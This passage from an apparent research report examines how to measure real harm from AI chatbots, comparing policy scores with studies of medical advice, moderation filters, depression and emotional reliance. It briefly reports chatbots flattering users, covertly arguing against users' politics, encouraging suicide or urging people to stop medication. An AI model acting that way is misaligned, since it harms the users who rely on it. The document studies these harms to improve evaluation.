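The same 500 losses are therefore consistent with violations causing a tenth of the realized harm, half of it or nearly all of it. If people in a crisis are more likely both to prompt a bad reply and to come to harm whatever the reply, even the estimate of 50 is too high. The violation, like the extra heartbeat, would then be more a sign of danger than a cause of it.

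### Good answers that did not help people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes an experiment in Britain that compared how models perform alone with how people perform when using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might mention. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

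Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one while talking to a person | Relevant conditions in the person's final answer, average (95% interval) |
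|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| No chatbot assigned | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Much of the loss happened before the model gave its answer. When Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, they found that 16 people had left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them added more later. There was also a loss after the answer, because people were not much better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the ones the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third were correct. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

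Tests without real users did not predict these failures. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80 percent where their users had scored below 20 percent. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, much as Anthropic does in its longer safety tests. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but they did well in different scenarios than real people did.

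This is strong evidence that a model's accuracy when tested alone is not a substitute for measuring what people learn from it. It is less direct evidence about policy scores, because Bean and colleagues measured medical accuracy, not policy compliance. The illnesses were also imaginary, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. Three models are too few to test whether better scores go with better results, although the table shows no sign that they do. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, and its users gave the weakest final answers.

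The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models and real users by December 2026. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer models, but it also gave the models case descriptions that were already written. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this is the underlying fault in such tests, because somebody has already turned the patient's complaint into a clinical description. Doctors arrive at that description by asking questions. In an older study of 80 new patients, the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap, but only a test with real users would show whether it does.

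### Better treatment plans in Kenya

A trial with real patients has measured both quality and outcomes. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, and in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant read the officer's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes.

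Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits preferred those written with the assistant. The odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the assistant as without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

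Agweyu and colleagues note that the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so it doesn't show that better plans made no difference. The trial shows that a change in expert ratings is much easier to detect than a change in health. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have reported a clear success without knowing whether patients recovered any faster.

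One reason policy scores and harm might diverge is that people don't always follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged about 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five of them and ignored almost a quarter. Raising the 92 percent to 99 would do little for patients whose clinicians ignore the warnings.

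### Would a filter have caught known incidents?

Another approach starts from incidents and checks whether a grader would have flagged them. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which they could obtain all or a large part of the conversation. They wrote a corrected version of each, then ran both sets through ten moderation systems (programs that flag unsafe text). For comparison, they prompted three general-purpose language models to do the same task using a list of ten hazards.

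| System | Incidents flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions wrongly flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the hazard list | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the hazard list | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o with the hazard list | 61 | 5 |

Much of the difference probably comes from what each system checks for. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, but most filters check for abuse, sex or violence and cannot check facts. Many also examine one message at a time, so they miss problems that emerge over a conversation. The language models did better with a policy that named the right hazards, but Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn up that list of hazards from these same incidents, whereas a developer has to write the policy before the incidents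 happen.

In the invented million conversations, 10 percent of the harm followed policy violations. RealHarm can't supply the equivalent figure for real use. Different systems flagged between about 10 and 90 percent of its incidents, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. They also defined harm as harm to the company that deployed the chatbot, which in almost 90 percent of cases meant damage to its reputation. Incidents also become public partly because the transcripts look shocking, so a grader would probably flag a smaller share of the conversations in which pleasant, reasonable-looking replies harmed people.

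### Linking transcripts to depression scores

The most direct test would be to grade people's conversations and then find out what happened to those people. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*. They collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire, and had a language model label the conversations.

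In the conversations examined for support-seeking, the 195 people with at least moderate depressive symptoms sought support 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for everyone else. ChatGPT's replies differed much less between the two groups. Its overall sycophancy score was 3.86 with the more depressed group and 3.83 with the others, and it suggested professional help at nearly the same rate (16.9 and 16.0 percent). It agreed uncritically somewhat more often with the more depressed group, but that difference did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the topic and the model.

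So a grader who scored only the replies would have learned little about which users were depressed. But this result can't show whether sycophancy harms anyone. People answered the questionnaire only once, so the researchers don't know whose symptoms had worsened, and nobody had validated the labels. Also, if ChatGPT flatters everyone about equally, its flattery could make everyone's symptoms slightly worse without producing a difference between depressed users and the rest.

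Psychotherapy offers a human comparison, because researchers have long graded therapists on how closely they follow a treatment manual. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found no meaningful link between those grades and how patients fared. A meta-analysis described in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* found that adherence explains less than 1 percent of the variation in young patients' outcomes. But trained therapists mostly behave acceptably, so we can infer little from these results about a therapist who encourages a patient to stop eating. Studies of chatbots could have the same limitation.

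### Whether a score can replace the outcome

Defenders of policy scores argue that some harms are too severe to let happen before acting, as when a chatbot explains suicide methods. The evidence supports them in this case, because a reply can lead directly to injury and a trial would be unethical and enormous. Even in the Kenyan clinics, detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. This justifies acting on violations, but it doesn't show that a developer who has removed them knows how much harm remains.

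They also point out that outcomes depend on many things a developer doesn't control, such as a user's family, illness and income. Agweyu and colleagues make a similar point about patients' recovery. This is a good reason not to blame a chatbot for every bad outcome among its users, but a weaker reason not to measure outcomes, since random assignment evens out such differences between the groups. Developers can also influence some of what users do. People in the British experiment left out symptoms, for example, and a chatbot can ask about them.

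Critics reply that a policy can omit the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81 percent covered only risks defined in advance. Only 36 of the tests distinguished between more and less severe harm. Averages can also mislead. HELM Safety combines five tests into one number, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that several separate traits predict models' responses far better than a single one does, so the average can rise because of a trait unrelated to the harm in question. This criticism is well supported. Filters in the RealHarm test missed factual errors they could not check, and the people who became less lonely during a break from AI had mostly been using it for ordinary, harmless work.

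A partial remedy from Yu and colleagues is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate. Given estimates of how common such requests are, it would answer about 11 requests per million about self-harm and 69 per million involving hate. Estimating harm from these counts requires the chance that a reply leads to a loss and the size of that loss. One answered request about self-harm could easily do more harm than six hateful jokes.

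The critics also object that a score stops tracking harm once developers optimize for it. If the policy rewards referrals to professional help, a developer can train the model to add a helpline number to every sad message. Compliance will rise sharply, but users may learn to skip the last line. Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may dismiss prompts that appear too often. The heart drugs show that a surrogate measure can improve while patients die, and the invented figures above show how a similar failure could happen with a chatbot. The risk is serious, but nobody has yet shown this happening with a real chatbot's policy score and real users' outcomes.

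A model can also score badly on policy while doing little apparent harm. A chatbot that secretly argues against its users' politics would fail almost any policy, but eight weeks of using one barely changed users' opinions. User ratings would not be a safer substitute for policy scores, because people rated conversations that could disempower them more favourably than average.

Given the current evidence, a developer can reasonably use a policy score to find dangerous replies, block them and notice when a new version produces more of them. But if violations fall by 65 percent, the developer can't reasonably conclude that harm has fallen by 65 percent or by any other specific amount.

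Large developers could find out whether such a conversion is possible. Technology companies already keep records of past randomized experiments, and *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a method for using these records to combine several short-term measurements into the best available predictor of a long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls such a prediction a surrogate index. For a chatbot, the index might combine the violation rate, the number of conversations after midnight and answers to a question about mood the next day. In medicine, existing records could supply the outcome. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly gave some patients access to a medical chatbot and followed their care through administrative records for months afterwards, so data exist on both the conversations and the outcomes.

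Measuring loneliness would require many survey responses. With 5,000 respondents in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02 standard deviations. If the true differences between versions are typically that small, half of the observed variation will be noise, and even a policy score that tracked the true differences perfectly could not correlate with the measured ones above about 0.71. Fifty such comparisons would require half a million responses.

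## Choosing and combining methods for a given harm

No AI developer has published evidence that a policy score is a valid measure of harm, so anyone who wants to measure harm also needs slower methods, usually more than one.

| Method | What it observes | Whom it misses | Denominator | Counterfactual | Time | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy score | A model's replies | Everyone, since it records no outcomes | Replies | Only for replies, by giving two models the same prompts | Days | The developer, or anyone with access to the model |
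| Aggregate usage analysis | What users and the model wrote | People harmed after the chat ends, and victims who never used the model | Conversations, or users if the logs are linked by account | None | Days to weeks | Whoever holds the logs |
| Following users | Feelings and behaviour over time | People who drop out or are too ill to answer | People surveyed | Weak, because users and non-users differ | Months to years | Anyone who can recruit users |
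| Randomized experiment | Differences between groups that chance created | People who refuse to join, and most rare harms | People assigned | Strong | Weeks to months | The developer for versions of its product, outsiders for breaks from it |
| Incident reports | Harms that somebody noticed | Victims who never connect the harm with AI or never report it | None | None | Days for one case, much longer for a pattern | Anyone, though only the company has the logs |

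### Matching the method to the harm

Four facts about a harm narrow the choice:

- How common is it? A survey of several thousand people can detect a harm that affects one user in 100. For one in 10,000, an experiment needs hundreds of thousands of people, so incident reports and medical records become the main sources.
- How long does it take to appear? A laboratory test can catch a misunderstanding that arises within one conversation. Loneliness that grows over six months requires contact with the same people six months later.
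- Who suffers it? Users can answer a questionnaire. If the victim is somebody else, the search has to start with whoever hears from victims, such as a bank or a hospital.
- Could someone recognise it from the transcript? If so, a grader can count it in the logs. If not, researchers have to ask people.

Emotional reliance develops slowly, mainly affects the user and is only partly visible in text. A user may tell a chatbot he loves it and come to no harm, or may give up evenings with friends and never mention it in the chat. The best evidence comes from surveying randomly assigned users, with chat logs as an early warning. Psychiatric records can cover the few who become seriously ill.

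Bad medical advice is easier to see in a transcript, at least for a doctor. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose that AI pick out the medical conversations and that experts judge whether the advice was wrong. A small sample is enough to estimate a rate. If doctors find 30 seriously wrong answers in 1,000, the estimated rate is 3 percent, give or take one point. To find out whether anyone was hurt, the operator could ask consenting users two weeks later whether they had changed their medication or put off seeing a doctor, and could check their medical records. Estimating how much of the harm the chatbot caused would take a randomized comparison with people's usual sources of advice.

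Measuring fraud against third parties calls for a different starting point, such as the scam messages themselves, because criminals won't admit to fraud in a survey and their victims may never have used a chatbot. Suppose a bank collects 1,000 scam emails from customers who lost money, and a developer finds the text of 30 of them in its model's replies. The model then helped with at least 3 percent of that sample, and probably more, since criminals can reword the model's output. The developer has to search the model's replies rather than users' messages, because people also paste suspicious emails into chatbots to ask whether they are genuine.

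It would be irresponsible to measure rare catastrophes, such as a mass poisoning planned with a model's help, by waiting for them to happen. The absence of such events is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since two years without one are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average as high as 1.5 a year. The available evidence concerns the potential for harm and comes from tests before release, reports of near misses, and monitoring of individual accounts. Privacy-protected usage analysis is a poor choice for these harms because it filters out rare behaviour.

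### What the methods cost

Developers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a Clio run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81 in 2024. Of this, $45 paid a small model to read 130 million tokens and write 10 million. Here is what the same number of tokens costs at the current rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* and on OpenAI's price list:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Cost for 100,000 conversations |
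|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, in 2024 | $0.25, $1.25 | $45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, $0.50 | $18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 | $1,440 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $1,800 |

Anthropic halves its prices for work that doesn't need an immediate answer. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens. If they averaged 20,000, the $18 would become about $208.

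Human checking is far more expensive. If a clinician charges $120 an hour and reads 12 conversations an hour, checking 1,000 conversations costs $10,000. A very rare harm may require checking the grader on 10,000 harmless conversations, which would cost $100,000.

Experiments also have to pay their participants. In the trial of a two-week break from AI, Zhao and colleagues offered everyone $22.25 for completing the surveys, on top of the bonuses for giving up AI ($80 for two weeks, $5.71 for one day). If all 625 people had earned the full amount, the total would have been

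306 × $80 + 319 × $5.71 + 625 × $22.25 ≈ $40,200

The real figure was lower because some people dropped out or went back to AI. The figure also excludes staff, software and recruitment costs, and the team screened 7,900 people to find its 625. Data collection took two months, from May to July 2026. A study with a single final survey would need 3,200 people to detect the observed effect reliably, which would cost about $208,000 at the same rates.

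Claude Haiku 5.5 could grade more than 200 million short conversations for $40,200, but the results wouldn't show whether taking a break from AI makes anyone less lonely.

### A programme for one suspected harm

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with two million users and suspects that a new model will increase their emotional reliance on it. As its main outcome, the company measures the share of users who say, after three months, that they depend on the chatbot for comfort and that this has disrupted their sleep, work or relationships. With the current model, 4 percent say so. The company decides that a rise of one percentage point, or 20,000 people, would be unacceptable.

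It plans to collect 6,000 answers from users of each model. The 95 percent margin on the difference will then be about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 6,000) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

Before testing anything, the company writes down what it will do:

- If the estimated rise is below 0.3 points, the whole interval lies below one point, and the company releases the model to everyone.
- If it is above 0.7 points, the whole interval lies above zero, and the company goes back to the old model.
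- If it is in between, the interval includes both zero and one point. The company keeps the release at its current size and surveys more people.

Under this rule, a model with no effect has an 80 percent chance of full release, while a model that adds one point has about a 3 percent chance. Setting the limit at half a point would give more protection but require four times as many answers.

The programme then has five parts. All the results are invented.

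1. Score the outputs before release. Clinicians write rules, such as "don't discourage the user from seeing friends", and a grader applies them to 2,000 simulated conversations with each model. The current model breaks a rule in 3.0 percent and the new one in 2.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. A clearly worse score would have stopped the release here.
2. Recruit people, then assign them at random. The company invites 200,000 randomly chosen users to a paid study, after an ethics committee has approved it. Of these, 20,000 agree, complete a first questionnaire and let the company link their answers to their use. Only then does a computer give half of the 200,000 the new model, so the model can't affect who joins. The company doesn't tell users which model they have.
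3. Classify the logs. After a month, a small model grades every conversation of 10,000 users from each group. At 40 short conversations per user, this costs about $144. Signs of strong attachment appear among 1.0 percent of users with the old model and 1.6 percent with the new one. Clinicians check 500 conversations from each group, with the users' consent, because the grader may make different mistakes on the two models.
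4. Repeat the survey after three months. In each group, 6,000 people answer. At $5 per questionnaire, the two rounds cost $160,000. Harmful reliance stands at 4.0 percent with the old model and 4.9 percent with the new one.
5. Keep an incident channel open throughout. Users and their relatives can report a problem, and a trained person reads every report within a day. One confirmed case in which the new model encouraged suicide would pause the release at once. The company receives nine reports about the new model and three about the old one.

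The incident counts are easier to interpret than those in a public database because the groups are the same size and publicity should affect reporting in both equally. Still, if the models were equally harmful, 12 reports would split at least this unevenly about 15 percent of the time.

The company goes back to the old model, even though the new one had a slightly better policy score, because harmful reliance rose by 0.9 points in the survey (interval 0.2 to 1.6). If the people who answered the survey resemble those who didn't, a full release would have harmed about 18,000 more users, though the interval runs from a few thousand to more than 30,000. The company should also check that dropout was similar in both groups.

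### When the signals disagree

The results could have pointed in other directions:

| What the company finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy score no worse, survey worse | The policy leaves out whatever is causing the harm | Withdraw the model, study consenting users' conversations and revise the policy |
| More attachment in the logs, survey no worse | The model invites affectionate language, the grader misjudges it, or the harm needs longer to develop | Release the model, check the grader and keep some users on the old model for a year |
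| Logs unchanged, survey worse | The harm happens outside the chat, for example because users stop ringing friends | Withdraw the model |
| Policy score worse, survey no worse | The violations are too rare or too minor to affect the survey | Correct the dangerous replies anyway |
| Serious incidents, everything else unchanged | The harm is rare, or the cases would have happened without the model | Investigate each case, and pause the release if the transcript suggests that the model contributed |

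"No worse" here means the estimated rise was below 0.3 points. A rise of 0.5 points would be inconclusive, and the company shouldn't treat it as reassurance just because the policy score looks good.

For a common harm, the survey should count for more than the logs and the policy score, because only the survey compares the outcome itself between randomly assigned groups. But 6,000 people per group are too few to rule out rare harms such as psychosis, so even one transcript in which the chatbot urges someone to stop taking their medication is reason to act, regardless of the survey results.

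### What gets in the way

Real companies would find this programme harder to run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from industry, universities and government. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what participants said with a review of 87 papers. The report collects opinions, so it is better evidence that the obstacles it describes exist than of how much each one matters.

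Participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and asked whether anyone had established baselines or decided how large a deviation should trigger a review. The hypothetical company could set its limit only because it already knew that 4 percent of users were harmfully reliant. To get such a baseline, most operators would have to survey users of their existing model before they had any particular reason to worry.

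One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Random assignment helps, because if unhappy people are keener to answer in both groups, both rates will be too high but the comparison may still be roughly right. The comparison fails if the new model changes who answers, for instance because its most attached users don't want to put it at risk.

Time is another obstacle. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects, and others struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. If a company replaced its model every two months, a three-month survey would outlast the model it was studying. The company could ask an ethics committee to approve one procedure for a series of models, and keep a small random group of users on each version until the survey ends.

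Smaller companies may not have the staff to measure harm well. Participants found it hard to hire qualified experts, and one warned that organizations without them could end up with blind spots and overconfidence. Such a company would do better to run one well-designed survey than to buy a monitoring dashboard its staff can't interpret. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, face a harder problem because they have no logs of private use and can't withdraw the model.

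### Who can reach the data

The invented company holds the logs, decides which model each user gets and can contact its users. Often no single organization can do all three. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, for the non-profit Partnership on AI) explains that a developer may have no data from the apps other companies build on its model. The app makers have the data, but privacy rules and competition may stop them from sharing it. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that AI also affects people who don't use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's software rejects. The applicant knows about the rejection but may not know that AI was involved.

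Outside researchers can learn a lot without a company's logs, as the trial in which people took a break from AI shows. But they can't randomly assign ChatGPT's ordinary users to its current model or the next one, which is the comparison the company needs when deciding whether to release the next model.

Working with the company gives researchers access to more conversations, but the company sets the terms. For its pilot with three outside groups, Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analyses and kept the final say over which data to share. The partnerships began in February 2026, and the results appeared in August. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the process is resource-intensive and slow by an AI laboratory's standards, which will make it difficult to expand. None of the groups could have run the programme above,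 because they couldn't follow users over time or assign them to different models.

An embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside a company with much of an employee's access, could check more. The assessor could confirm that the company set its limit before seeing the results, look for unpublished experiments, and draw a separate sample of conversations to test the grader. But even an assessor with full access could not tell how lonely users are if the company has never asked them. The assessor would be less independent if the company could end the arrangement or remove findings before publication.

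### When a developer measures its own harm

A developer that studies its own product has a financial interest in finding no harm. Without falsifying anything, it could choose a mild outcome to measure, stop the study before a slow harm appears, or leave an unwelcome result unpublished. If the invented company had seen the rise of 0.9 points before setting its limit, it could have decided that only a rise of two points mattered. Participants in the US workshops asked how anyone could trust internal monitoring for compliance, given how often compliance fails.

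However, taking some of the choices away from developers makes more sense than excluding them, because only they can assign their users to different models and withdraw a harmful one the same day. A company could publish its outcome, sample size and limit before the release, let an independent group hold and analyse the survey answers, and agree in advance that the group will publish whatever it finds.

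Few companies have a reason to measure and report harm voluntarily. One that surveys its users and reports 18,000 likely cases of harmful reliance will look worse than a competitor that ran no survey, and may attract lawsuits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that policymakers should require companies to publish how often each kind of harmful output occurs if they won't do so voluntarily. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to make companies give outside assessors and vetted researchers access. They point out that credit card companies already supply anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics.

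A legal duty to report would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to do so, but it would have to cover outcomes as well as outputs, or companies would report only policy scores. Regulators would also need to specify the questionnaire, the follow-up period and how to choose the users. If each company defined emotional reliance itself, the one with the narrowest definition would report the least harm.
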